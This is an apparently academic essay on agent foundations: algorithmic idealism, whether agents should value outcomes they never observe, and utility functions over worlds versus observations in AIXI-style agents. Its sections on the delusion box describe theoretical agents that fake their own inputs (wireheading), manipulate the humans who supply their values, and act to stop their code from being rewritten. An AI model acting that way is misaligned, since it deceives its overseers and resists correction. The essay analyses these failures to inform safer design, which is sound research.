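The philosopher Kelvin McQueen, who defends realism about the external world in the exchange with Müller, asks what the chances are chances *of*. The second assumption seems to require a self that passes from one state to another, but the theory also identifies a person with a pattern, and the next state is a different pattern. McQueen compares these options to two theories of personal identity that Derek Parfit discussed, one in which selves are fundamental and one in which they are not, and argues that neither gives the chances a clear meaning. The problem is less serious for Solomonoff's predictor, because its probabilities can be degrees of belief about the next symbol in one machine's memory.

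Müller considers the present model defective because its observers never forget anything. Each state contains all the earlier ones, and both theorems depend on strings that grow forever. He is working on a replacement, but until it exists nobody can say which of the stranger predictions will still follow.

Another difficulty is that, for any particular finite state, a suitable choice of reference machine can make the chance of the next bit almost any number between 0 and 1. Müller accepts this and suggests that nature may not have enough structure to fix the number. His theory is then informative about long-run regularities but gives the dying patient no definite probability of waking up.

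The predictions about Charlie and the patient are also private, since nobody else could check them. Müller argues that we should trust the theory because of its predictions that everyone can check. However, Solomonoff's theorem guarantees that the theory will agree with any computable physics in the long run, so the success of those predictions supports an ordinary physicalist account equally well. Müller's best reply is that his theory explains why there seem to be simple laws, whereas physicalists assume them. That would be a real advantage, but the explanation depends on the theorem with the small lower bound.

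Other work on the view has become more cautious. According to the revised version of *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), the original sometimes presented proposed solutions as established results and drew conclusions about personal identity that do not follow from the postulates. The revision describes algorithmic idealism as an active research programme.

### Which differences survive more data

Many of the differences between the two kinds of prior disappear as data come in. A reasoner that starts out unsure whether it is a robot or a clump of dust soon finds out, and it can learn about evolution from fossils. If someone covers its camera, it learns that physics goes on as before. Until the relevant readings arrive, a long bridge rule mainly slows learning. For a passive predictor, the penalty is a fixed number of bits, but an agent that learns by trial and error may need far more time.

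Two reasoners can keep expecting different things when no reading corrects them. An agent may never try the action that would prove it wrong, and a reasoner that expects to survive its own destruction will receive no reading that shows its mistake. Giving Boltzmann brains equal shares of probability can also keep causing trouble in a universe that lasts forever, because after each ordinary second there are still more fluctuations that match the longer record. But that dispute is mostly about how to divide probability among copies, which physicalists disagree about among themselves.

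A designer who only wants accurate predictions of a long stream therefore has little reason to prefer a prior over worlds. There is a stronger case for such a prior in a machine that chooses its own experiments or that someone could damage, copy or switch off.

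## Whether an agent should value what it will never observe

An agent with a physicalist hypothesis space can represent things it will never observe, but that gives it no reason to care about them. Philosophers who ask whether people have such a reason are usually arguing about one of three claims:

- **The preference claim:** a person can want something to be the case even though they will never find out whether it is.
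- **The welfare claim:** something a person never finds out about can make that person's own life go better or worse.
- **The duty claim:** people ought to care about some of the things they will never find out about.

These claims are independent. Someone who leaves money to a hospital wants patients to recover after their own death. They need not think that the recoveries will benefit a dead person, or that everyone has a duty to leave money to hospitals. A designer who wants a machine to act on unobserved outcomes needs only the preference claim, but much of the literature is about welfare.

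### Nozick's experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) describes a device that stimulates the brain of a person floating in a tank, giving them the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend. The user picks two years of experiences from a large library, comes out briefly to pick the next two years, and believes while inside that the experiences are real. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to look after others. Nozick asks whether you would plug in, and what could matter to you apart from how your life feels "from the inside".

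Nozick argues against the view that only experiences determine how well a person's life goes. Hedonism, which counts only pleasure and pain, is the best-known version. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that under such theories, winning a Nobel Prize can still be good for the winner, but only because of the experiences it causes. If any such theory is true, the experience machine offers the best life available.

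Nozick expects people to refuse to plug into the experience machine, and he gives three reasons. They want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

He then imagines a "result machine", which produces in the world any result its user would have produced. He finds this disturbing as well, because it lives the user's life for them. So part of the resistance to these machines comes from wanting to act for oneself. An agent that only wanted lamp B to be lit would not object to the result machine.

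In a 1989 version, Nozick made the choice last for life and added a more ordinary case. A man is happy because he thinks his wife is faithful and his children love him, but his wife is having affairs and his children detest him. Few people would wish such a life on their own children. Nozick says the man wants his wife to be faithful and his children to love him, and takes pleasure in this because he thinks it is true.

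But a person can refuse the experience machine without judging that it would be bad for them. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, says she would refuse because she would never learn what happened to the people she loves, and she would want to know even if knowing did her no good. Refusals are therefore better evidence of what people want than of what is good for them. "Experientialism", her name for the view that only mental states have value for a person, could be true even if everyone refused.

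### What people choose

Most people refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 84 percent of Dan Weijers's participants did not want to plug in when given Nozick's 1974 scenario, and neither did 71 percent in a 2018 study by Hindriks and Douven that used a shorter version.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were refusing to give up a familiar life, whether or not it was real. Psychologists call this tendency to favour the present state of affairs because it is familiar status quo bias. In 2010 he published a study that reversed the scenario. As The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man arrives, explains that your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

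De Brigard gave different versions to groups of 24 students. When the real life was that of a prisoner in a maximum-security prison, 87 percent chose to stay in the machine. When the students learned nothing about the real life, 46 percent chose to stay. When it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50 percent did. (With groups this small, the last two figures differ by one student.)

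The prison result is unsurprising because prison is unpleasant. The Monaco result is more informative, because half the students turned down a life that was real and probably more enjoyable. Status quo bias explains this well, but these students weren't simply choosing the most pleasant experiences, and someone who stays in their current life to keep their friends may not be biased at all.

Weijers argued that reversed scenarios are biased too, and tried to remove the bias in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). He changed Nozick's scenario in steps and compared the answers:

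| Version of the choice | Drop from the previous version | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's scenario | – | 84% |
| Fewer irrelevant factors | 16 points | about 68% |
| The same choice, made for a stranger | 12 points | about 56% |
| A stranger for whom neither life is the status quo | 12 points | about 44% |

Some of the original refusals came from people who had not accepted the scenario. Weijers found that 34 percent of those who refused had rejected one of its conditions, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Training in philosophy evidently doesn't prevent this, since in a 2018 study by Löhr, 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality had either rejected a condition or imagined something the scenario did not include, compared with 39 percent of the laypeople who chose reality.

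Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, conclude that the usual experience machine argument against hedonism fails for two reasons. When the scenario is free of confounding factors, no vast majority favours reality. Where such a majority does exist, the importance of reality is not the best explanation for it. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion as another possible reason people refuse the machine, and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

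Status quo bias probably explains much of the 40-point fall. Removing the stranger's status quo took away 12 points, and choosing for someone else may also weaken the bias. But the bias does not explain why about 44 percent still chose reality when there was no familiar life to protect. If everyone judged lives by experience alone, almost no one would have chosen reality except people who misunderstood the question.

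Asking people to choose for a stranger instead of themselves also changes what their answers measure. People choosing for themselves can act on anything they want, while people choosing for a stranger are more likely to ask what would be good for the stranger. Some may want reality for themselves without thinking that it makes a life better. The experiments therefore weaken an argument about welfare that relied on nearly everyone agreeing. They do little damage to the preference claim, which requires only that some people can want more than experiences.

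### The stranger on the train

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions and her fears of failing. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows they will never meet again and the desire will fade. In a later version, the stranger has an apparently fatal disease and is cured long after Parfit has forgotten the meeting.

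Some philosophers hold that a person's life goes better whenever one of their desires is fulfilled. This theory implies that the cure is good for Parfit, which he finds implausible. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* recounts a starker example from Shelly Kagan, in which someone wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime. The same theory implies that this person is better off if the number is prime.

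One way to exclude such cases is what James Griffin called the experience requirement, the rule that nothing makes a person's life better unless it enters their experience. In *Happiness* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), Griffin reports that some philosophers find this too strict, because people want posthumous fame, or a good reputation among people they will never know about, and these things seem to improve their lives. Others worry that dropping the requirement would count too many things as improving a life. Griffin wants people in the twenty-fifth century to flourish, but he doesn't think their flourishing will retroactively improve his own life.

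His solution is a list of the things that make a life better, such as happiness, knowledge, accomplishment and personal relations. The flourishing of distant successors may be left out simply because it is none of these. This answer is sensible, but it requires someone to have already decided what belongs on the list.

Parfit prefers what he calls the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. He imagines an exile who can never hear from his children again. If an avalanche kills one of them, this is not bad for the exile, however much he wanted the child to live. But if the children's lives go wrong because he brought them up badly, that is bad for him even if he never learns of it, because he wanted to succeed as a parent and failed. Parfit thinks this holds even if their lives go wrong only after the exile has died.

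It is hard to separate desires whose satisfaction benefits a person from those whose satisfaction does not. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, objects that a team's win seems good for a devoted fan even though the fan's desire was about the team. He calls this the problem of remote desires and says it still has no accepted solution.

Other philosophers keep the experience requirement. Bramble, in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, uses it as the main motivation for hedonism. But Hawkins points out that one can reject experientialism and still keep the requirement. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* does this by holding that a person benefits from an outcome only if they want it, it happens and they are aware of it. Someone in Nozick's tank gains nothing from seeming to write a novel, because there is no novel. Parfit doesn't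 benefit from the stranger's cure either, because he never hears about it.

These theories disagree about whether the cure is good for Parfit, but none denies that he wanted it. Parfit explains why people confuse wanting something with its being good for them. If it were rational to pursue only one's own interests, then helping the stranger could be rational only if her success were good for the helper. Anyone who thinks that helping her is rational would then be under pressure to say that her success is good for the helper. Parfit rejects this view of rationality, so he can say that acting on the desire is not irrational even when it is bad for the person who acts.

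This matters for artificial agents, which may have no welfare. A machine can rank outcomes and choose between them even if no outcome is good or bad for the machine.

### A ship beyond the horizon

In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Yudkowsky first discusses a photon that nobody will see again, then a ship full of colonists launched at nearly the speed of light towards a distant supercluster of galaxies. By the time the ship arrives, the expansion of the universe will prevent any message from getting back. He asks whether the launch would be worth the effort, purely for the sake of the people who will live there.

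The answer depends partly on whether the ship still exists after it passes out of reach. As with the photon, well-tested laws imply that it does, so Yudkowsky calls the ship an "implied invisible". A special event that destroyed it out of sight would be an "additional invisible". In *The Fabric of Real Things*, he explains that people can still refer to the ship because they have seen the shipyard that caused it to exist.

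Suppose launching a colony ship past the horizon, from which nothing can return, uses up 10 units of value. A thriving colony is worth 100, and the colony has a 90 percent chance of thriving. The launch is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80. If the ship ceased to exist at the horizon, the launch would be worth −10. An agent that values only its own future observations assigns the launch −10 in both cases, because it will never observe the colony. It would therefore not launch the ship even if it were certain the colony would thrive.

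A verificationist, who holds that a claim has no content beyond the observations that could test it, can reply that this agent isn't missing anything. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argues that existence is a relation between things that interact, so a photon that can no longer affect Yudkowsky has stopped existing relative to him, and whether it exists relative to anything else is irrelevant. Another says there is no point in arguing about whether anything exists beyond the range at which it could affect us, because people on both sides expect the same experiences. For a verificationist, "the colonists thrive" and "the colonists vanish" have the same content, so an agent can't meaningfully prefer one to the other.

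A third commenter answers by imagining a sealed box that tortures a person for fifty years and then destroys all the evidence. Nobody outside will ever observe the torture, but the commenter still strongly opposes it. The example shows how strange the verificationist reply is, though a committed verificationist could accept the strangeness.

A better answer is that the colonists will observe what happens to them. To dismiss their fate, the verificationist has to count only the observations of the person launching the ship. But that person's future observations have not happened yet either, so the verificationist needs a reason to count them and not the colonists'. Even phenomenalists such as Mill and Pelczar count the experiences of other possible observers.

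The verificationist might say instead that people launch the ship for the pleasant thought that the colony will thrive. We can test this by offering someone a choice between a colony that thrives while they hear that it failed, and one that fails while they hear that it thrived. Anyone who chooses the first is not acting for the sake of a pleasant thought.

Caring about unobserved things has a drawback, because observation cannot always correct the beliefs that the agent acts on. Yudkowsky imagines undetectable demons that will torture an enormous number of people if you say the word "niblick". He normally advises people not to bother with additional invisible things, but he admits that this case is an exception in theory. If the number of victims is large enough, even a tiny probability that the demons exist could outweigh every reason for saying the word.

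Lamp B raises a milder form of the same problem. Suppose an agent wants B to be lit, and its prior gives programs N, S and O weights in the ratio 16:4:1. B has a 4/21 chance of being lit if the switch is on and a 1/21 chance if it is off, so the agent turns the switch on. If the prior had favoured O over S, the agent would have turned the switch off, and nothing it observed could have shown which choice was right. The ship is a better case for caring about the unobserved, since tested laws predict that it continues past the horizon.

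### Whether anyone ought to care

None of this proves the duty claim. A person can believe the colonists exist and be indifferent to them without being wrong about physics. Nozick says that contact with reality is important whether or not people desire it. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, if most people value something, it does not follow that everyone should. At most, the value of reality might be the best explanation of why so many people care about it, and status quo bias is now a rival explanation for some of the evidence.

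Even a hedonist can accept the case for caring about the colonists, because it does not depend on that argument. If pleasure and pain are all that matter to how a life goes, then the colonists' pleasure and pain matter to how their lives go, regardless of who can observe them. A hedonist who gives everyone's welfare equal weight therefore has a strong reason to launch the ship, and would want an artificial agent in charge of the launch to value experiences that its own sensors will never register.

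## Writing a utility function over worlds instead of observations

An agent in charge of launching the colony ship needs a utility function that can take the colony as input. AIXI's utility function can't do this because it adds up rewards, which all arrive through the agent's own input channel. The obvious remedy is to change what the function takes as input.

### From rewards to programs

The designs below keep AIXI's alternating averages over percepts and choices of the best action. They change only the score at the end of the formula, which in AIXI is

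[rₜ + … + rₘ] × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The sum is over all programs q that print the percepts e₁ … eₘ when given the actions a₁ … aₘ, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits.

A more general design replaces the total reward with a function u of the whole record:

u(a₁e₁ … aₘeₘ) × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

A history-based utility function takes the agent's actions as part of its input, so a designer can give a low score to any record in which the agent tampers with its sensor. Alex Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, objects that such a rule would have to be perfect, because the agent would exploit any flaw in it.

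Mennen starts from the fact that a deterministic program and a sequence of actions together settle everything that happens in the world the program describes. The utility function can therefore take the program itself as input. To make room for it, Mennen moves the score inside the sum, where it can differ from one program to the next:

Σ U(q, a₁ … aₘ) × 2^(−ℓ(q))

The utility function U can run program q on the actions and evaluate everything q computes, including values q never prints. In the two-lamp room, U can read variable B in programs S and O.

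Mennen assumes that U is bounded above and below. Without bounds, the expected utility may not exist. If U counted lit lamps, for example, the terms of the sum would keep growing, because a program of n bits has a weight of 2^(−n), but some short programs build worlds with far more than 2^n lit lamps. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) proves that, under certain assumptions about the hypothesis space, the expected utility of every policy is undefined if the utility function is unbounded.

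If an agent has no last turn, its utility function must meet a further condition. In Mennen's example, the agent can output a or b on each turn. Its utility is 1 − 1/n if it first outputs b on turn n, and 0 if it never does. On every turn it would do better to wait one more turn, so it waits forever and gets 0. Mennen excludes such cases by requiring U to be continuous, which means that if action sequences match a given sequence for more and more initial turns, their utilities must approach that sequence's utility.

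Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, arrived at a similar idea, which he calls a model-based utility function. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, has the agent learn a model of its environment from its record and then rate what happens in the model. In outline, if q* is the most likely model given the record h, the utility of the record is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q*) × v(z)

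Here z is a possible history of the model's internal states and v(z) is its rating. Hibbard's models involve chance, so the record doesn't determine what the hidden states were, and the agent has to average over the possible histories. Mennen's agent averages over all the programs that fit, whereas Hibbard's uses the best one.

### Replacing a world with a record

Mennen's post responded to a proposal by another contributor, Anja, for agents with history-based utility. In the comments, Anja pointed out that Mennen's design was a special case of the earlier one, and Mennen corrected the weights in Anja's formula. The result is a lemma that, for a given prior and a finite lifetime, every world-based utility function has a history-based replacement that leads to the same choices.

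The proof takes a few lines. Let h be a complete record, a the actions in it, and ξ(h) the total weight of the programs that fit it. Define the replacement as

u(h) = [Σ U(q, a) × 2^(−ℓ(q))] / ξ(h)

where the sum again covers the programs that fit h. This is the average utility of the worlds that fit the record, weighted by their probabilities. The history-based agent gives h a score of u(h) × ξ(h). The factor ξ(h) cancels, which leaves Σ U(q, a) × 2^(−ℓ(q)), the score that Mennen's agent gives to the same record. Since the rest of the formula is identical, the two agents value every action equally and choose alike. A record that no program fits has no weight, so its utility doesn't matter.

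The lemma also holds in the other direction. We can turn any history-based function u into a world-based one by defining U(q, a) as the u-value of the record that q and a produce.

Suppose the agent in the two-lamp room has one turn left, and U is 1 if lamp B ends up lit and 0 otherwise. Programs N, S and O have weights in the ratio 16:4:1, and we can ignore all the others.

| Action | Reading | B is lit under | Value with N, S and O | Value with N excluded |
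|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on | 1 | S | 4/21, or 0.19 | 0.8 |
| Switch off | 0 | O | 1/21, or 0.05 | 0.2 |

The history-based replacement gives 4/21 to the record "on, 1" and 1/21 to the record "off, 0". It depends only on the switch and the sensor, but an agent that maximises it acts exactly as if it wanted lamp B to be lit.

The two kinds of utility function are not interchangeable, because 4/21 and 1/21 combine a preference about lamp B with a belief about it. On the reference machine that favoured matching pairs of lamps, where the ratio was 4:16:1, the same preference produces 16/21 and 1/21. If a designer calculates the replacement utility function with the first prior and installs it in an agent whose own prior favours O over S, the agent will turn the switch on, even though by its own probabilities B is more likely to be lit with the switch off.

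The replacement, u, is also much harder to write down than U. U can be a few lines of code that run a program and read one variable. Calculating u for even one record requires dividing one sum over all the programs that fit the record by another. No computer can calculate this ratio exactly, for the same reason that none can calculate Solomonoff's predictions. This calculation is the "second induction system" that Bensinger's reader suspected any adequate function of the readings would contain.

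Program N causes trouble for both versions. It is the shortest of the three because it leaves out the lamp that the agent cares about, and it has 16/21 of the probability. Excluding N doesn't change which action is better, but it changes how much utility the agent will give up to take that action. Suppose turning the switch on uses up 0.3 of utility. With N included, turning it on has an expected utility of 0.19 − 0.3 = −0.11, so the agent leaves it off. With N excluded, turning it on has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, compared with 0.2 for leaving it off, so the agent turns it on.

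An agent that relies on a single best model does worse here. All three programs fit the readings perfectly, so the most likely model is N, and both actions are worth 0. The best model will also leave out anything else that never affects the agent's inputs, because describing it makes a program longer without improving its predictions. The designer can restrict the hypothesis space to programs that include lamp B, but this makes the agent certain that B exists. That certainty is reasonable if the designer installed the lamp, but much less so if nobody has looked behind the wall.

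### The delusion box

Mennen wanted to prevent an agent from seizing control of its own inputs, which AI researchers call wireheading. Ring and Orseau had studied this problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), using an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the environment and the agent. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an instruction to the environment and a program for the box. The box runs its program on whatever the environment sends, and the agent observes only the result. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged.

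Ring and Orseau consider four agents that plan much as AIXI does. All four have history-based utility functions, and three of them use the box.

The reinforcement-learning agent maximizes reward, a number between 0 and 1 in each observation, so it programs the box to show a reward of 1 every time. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and let r̄ be the average reward per turn it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least p per turn. Not using it is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), which assumes the agent would earn the maximum reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box whenever p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), and may use it at lower values of p. If r̄ is 0.5, the threshold is 2/3.

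The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and each turn of delay halves that utility. It can program the box to display the shortest run of observations that counts as success. Suppose that run takes 3 turns and actually reaching the goal takes 10. If the box exists, faking success is worth 2^7 = 128 times as much as reaching the goal, so the agent uses the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/128.

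The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 for each observation it predicts correctly. A predictor makes fewer mistakes learning a simple fact than a complicated one, and "there is a box here" is simpler than a full description of the environment behind it. The agent therefore learns about the box first. It then programs the box to print something predictable in place of observations the agent might have got wrong.

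The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. If it makes the box print a pattern the agent chose, every environment with a box still fits its observations. The agent has to observe what the environment sends to narrow these down, so it has a reason to leave the box alone.

Ring and Orseau present these as arguments, not formal proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeker covers a version that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. Even if it does, an agent that declines the box need not care about what its designer cares about. For example, the knowledge-seeker has no interest in lamp B, because no reading could rule out one of S and O without also ruling out the other.

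Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement learner with a delusion box can give itself the maximum reward on every turn for as long as its code stays intact, so it only has to prevent changes to its code. They argue that in a simplified case, where the only alternative to the agent's code is a program that always sets the observation to 0, the best reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to survive.

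Some critics of AIXI describe its motivation as "preference solipsism", meaning that everything it ultimately values is a state of itself. Unlike a philosophical solipsist, who doubts that anything exists outside their own mind, a preference solipsist can have an accurate and detailed model of the outside world, but it uses the model only to predict and control its own inputs. As such an agent learns about its hardware, it will find that the circuit registering its reward predicts the reward better than any outside event. Controlling that circuit is then the most reliable way to get reward. This is a success by the agent's own utility function, so making the agent more intelligent wouldn't correct the behavior.

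### Does a world-based utility function prevent tampering?

Mennen writes that with U inside the sum, "there is no danger of the agent wireheading". In a simple case that supports this, lamp A has failed. The agent can either try to repair it, which works with probability 0.7, or shine a torch at the sensor, which guarantees a reading of 1 but leaves the lamp dark.

| Utility function | Repair the lamp | Shine a torch at the sensor |
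|---|---|---|
| 1 if the sensor reads 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 1 if lamp A is lit | 0.7 | 0 |

The world-based agent repairs the lamp. If it has turns to spare, it also has a reason to keep its sensor working, because otherwise it can't tell whether it needs to try again.

But the choice of input doesn't produce this result by itself. Since every history-based function can be rewritten as a world-based one, a designer could have U add up the rewards a program prints, and Mennen's agent would then behave exactly like AIXI. A history-based function also doesn't have to reward the torch. The history includes the agent's actions, so u can give "torch, 1" a score of 0, as the replacement in the lemma would. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker cannot make this distinction because its utility function takes only observations as input. The agent resists the torch when its score depends on the lamp, and that dependence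 is more natural to specify in a world-based function.

The designer must still get U to find the lamp in every program. Anja told Mennen that the proposal solves wireheading only if we can specify which environments contain things like delusion boxes. Suppose that, in programs with a combined probability of 0.8, U mistakes the variable for the sensor's reading for the variable for lamp A. The torch is then worth 0.8 and the repair is still worth 0.7, so the agent uses the torch. Mennen replied that AIXI already considers programs that send the agent identical inputs while doing different things in the background. This is true, and it means that the agent can represent the possibility that its inputs are fake. But it doesn't help U decide which background counts as a lit lamp, so Anja seems right that the same problem remains in a different form. (It gets harder when the agent's model of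 the world changes and the old variables disappear.)

Anja limited the objection to delusion boxes because AIXI's formalism places the agent outside its environment. A delusion box changes only what reaches the agent. No program in the sum describes the agent's own computation, so U cannot penalise tampering with that computation.

A utility function defined over the right part of the world can still reward tampering. Suppose a designer has U measure how well the world satisfies human values, and the agent learns those values from people. Because people are part of the world, the agent could raise its score by making them easier to please. Hibbard calls this corrupting the reward generator and treats it as a separate problem from self-delusion. His remedy is a utility function that rates the world at one time by the values people hold at a different time. An agent that has to judge next year's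 world by the values people have today gains nothing by changing their values in between.

A good utility function over worlds removes the reward for a false reading itself, but an agent may still interfere with its inputs as a means to something else. Ring and Orseau observe that an environment might rewrite any agent that doesn't use the delusion box, so even an agent that only wants to preserve its code would use it. Similarly, an agent that wants lamp A lit would cover its sensor if someone would otherwise smash the lamp.

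### Programs selected for their predictions

If AIXI's assumptions were literally true, the environment would be a program in the hypothesis space of Mennen's design, and U would rate that program along with its rivals. As with lamp B, though, evidence would never change the program's odds against rivals that make the same predictions.

A real agent is smaller than the world that contains it, so its hypothesis space contains no exact description of that world, and the agent can apply its utility function U only to approximations. Learning from data favours approximations that predict the agent's inputs well, but these may be inaccurate about whatever U measures.

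Suppose one approximation gives each actual reading a probability of 0.99 on average and is wrong about lamp B, while another gives each reading 0.98 and is right about B. If they start out equally probable, then after 1,000 readings the odds are about 26,000 to 1 in favour of the one that is wrong about B. The agent then acts on a false belief about B, and more data of the same kind will make it more confident in the wrong approximation.

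A defender can answer that the two kinds of accuracy usually go together, since a model that predicts a camera's pictures well has probably got the objects in front of the camera roughly right. This is plausible for things that have a large effect on the inputs, but not for things with little or no effect. Model errors also matter more for an agent that maximises U than for a passive predictor, because the agent looks for the actions that score best, and those may be the ones whose consequences the model gets wrong.

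Hibbard accepts that his proposal needs an accurate model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. The example is fair, but an agent has many ways to find out what a pistol is before it pulls the trigger, while the model that is wrong about lamp B could keep beating other models at prediction forever.

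### Histories that may end

The formulas so far rate complete records of m turns. But the Solomonoff prior is a semimeasure, so some probability is missing after any record. A designer who replaces AIXI's rewards with a utility function has to decide what utility to assign to that missing probability. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter work out two answers.

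One answer is to treat the missing probability as the agent's chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this interpretation turns each semimeasure into exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories. The designer then assigns a utility to every history, finite or infinite, and the agent maximises expected utility.

The other answer is to treat the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. The agent considers every way of dividing it among the possible continuations and plans for the worst division. The resulting value is called a Choquet integral. If the utility function has no negative values, this method is equivalent to giving each unfinished history the utility of its worst possible continuation.

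Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment shows how much can depend on this. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it, the interaction has a 1/2 chance of ending before the reward arrives. A reward on turn t is weighted by 2^(−t), so a reward of 1 on every turn forever is worth 1 in total.

| Policy | Missing probability as death | Missing probability as ignorance |
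|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

If endings are deaths, action 2 is worth (2 × 1/2 × 1/2) + (2 × 1/4 × 1/4) + …, or 2/3, and the agent chooses the safe action. If endings are gaps in the agent's knowledge, the worst continuation is a reward of 1 per turn, the minimum in this environment. An agent whose predictions run out after t rewards of 2 then expects at least 2 − 2^(−t) in total. Predictions run out at that point with probability 2^(−(t+1)), so the average of this minimum over all t is 4/3, and the agent prefers the action that may destroy it.

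The two answers agree when 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative. The worst continuation is then a reward of 0 forever, which is worth the same as death, so both answers give AIXI's usual value. They differ again when rewards can be negative. Suppose every reward is either −1 or 0, and the agent expects −1 on every turn unless it pulls a lever that ends the interaction. If the ending counts as death, pulling the lever is worth 0 and the agent pulls it, but if the ending counts as ignorance, the agent assumes the worst, −1 per turn, and has no reason to prefer the lever.

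Wyeth and Hutter also find that the pessimistic value is easier to approximate. If a computer can approach the utility function and the agent's beliefs from below, it can also approach the pessimistic value from below. This isn't true in general for utilities that treat endings as death. The advantage is practical and doesn't make the pessimism correct. Wyeth and Hutter say that ignorance alone does not justify planning for the worst, and suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute the missing probability instead.

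A utility function over worlds can value what happens after the agent's observations end. A program can keep computing after it stops printing, just as the colony can thrive after the agent that launched it has been destroyed. Mennen's formula for a finite lifetime omits this value because it sums only over programs that print a percept on every turn up to m. A world in which the agent is destroyed early therefore adds nothing to the score, however well things go there. Suppose launching the ship destroys the agent and creates a colony worth 1, while staying at home is worth 0.1. Mennen's agent scores the launch at 0, so it stays at home.

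The designer can fix this by adding the programs that stop printing early and letting U rate everything they go on to compute. The agent then launches the ship. But there is no general method for determining whether a program that has stopped printing will print again, so the agent can't always know which worlds it has permanently left.

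## Keeping values attached when the world model changes

A utility function that depends on a variable B works only while the agent's hypotheses contain B. Learning can replace one set of variables with another, and the new ontology may not include the things the agent's goal refers to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis.

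### Diamonds and physics

The standard example is an agent that wants to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes a hypothetical case in which the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei. In their agent's model, every atom is a basic object with a type number, and carbon is type 6. The utility function counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others.

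Suppose the programmers allow only hypotheses about universes of such atoms, and the agent then sees experimental results that depend on quantum mechanics. None of its hypotheses describes the real universe, so the most probable one is the simplest atomic universe that reproduces the data. According to Arbital, this would probably be a universe with a gigantic computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to make diamonds outside the simulation, in a place that doesn't exist.

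Adding quantum universes to the hypothesis space doesn't help if the utility function gives them all the same score. Even if they have 99.9 percent of the probability, they cannot affect a choice between actions, so the agent acts entirely on the remaining 0.1 percent, the universes that contain what Arbital calls "fundamental carbon".

A person who learned nuclear physics would decide that a carbon atom is an atom whose nucleus has six protons. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and offers no formula for it. Even this obvious rebinding raises a new question of whether to count carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* counts it by stipulation. Physics could not have settled this question, because it concerns what the designer values. A real agent would probably face such problems long before it discovered new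 physics, for instance when it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

A commenter on the article faults the example for tempting people to write definitions by hand. An agent that learned from its perceptions what "programmer" refers to could use the same mechanism to find programmers again under a new physical theory. This is a good objection to hand-written definitions if the agent learned the right concept.

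### De Blanc's map between models

De Blanc works with models with a finite number of hidden states. On each turn, the model takes the agent's action x, moves to a new state and produces a sensor reading. A matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each next state for action x, with one column for each current state. A matrix A gives the probability of each reading in each state. The possible actions and readings are the same in every model.

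To carry a utility function from an old model (0) to a new one (1), de Blanc looks for a matrix φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The new state j then inherits an average of the old utilities:

U₁(j) = Σᵢ φᵢⱼ × U₀(i)

A second matrix, ψ, translates old states into new ones. (De Blanc writes it as φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.) With good translations, each model can stand in for the other. Someone could predict the result of an action in the new model by translating the current state into the old model, applying the action there and translating the result back. De Blanc measures the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q), which is the expected extra log loss from predicting with Q when P is correct, added up over the columns. The best φ and ψ minimise

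Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

(The sensor terms here follow de Blanc's description, because the printed formula includes an extra matrix in each that doesn't fit.)

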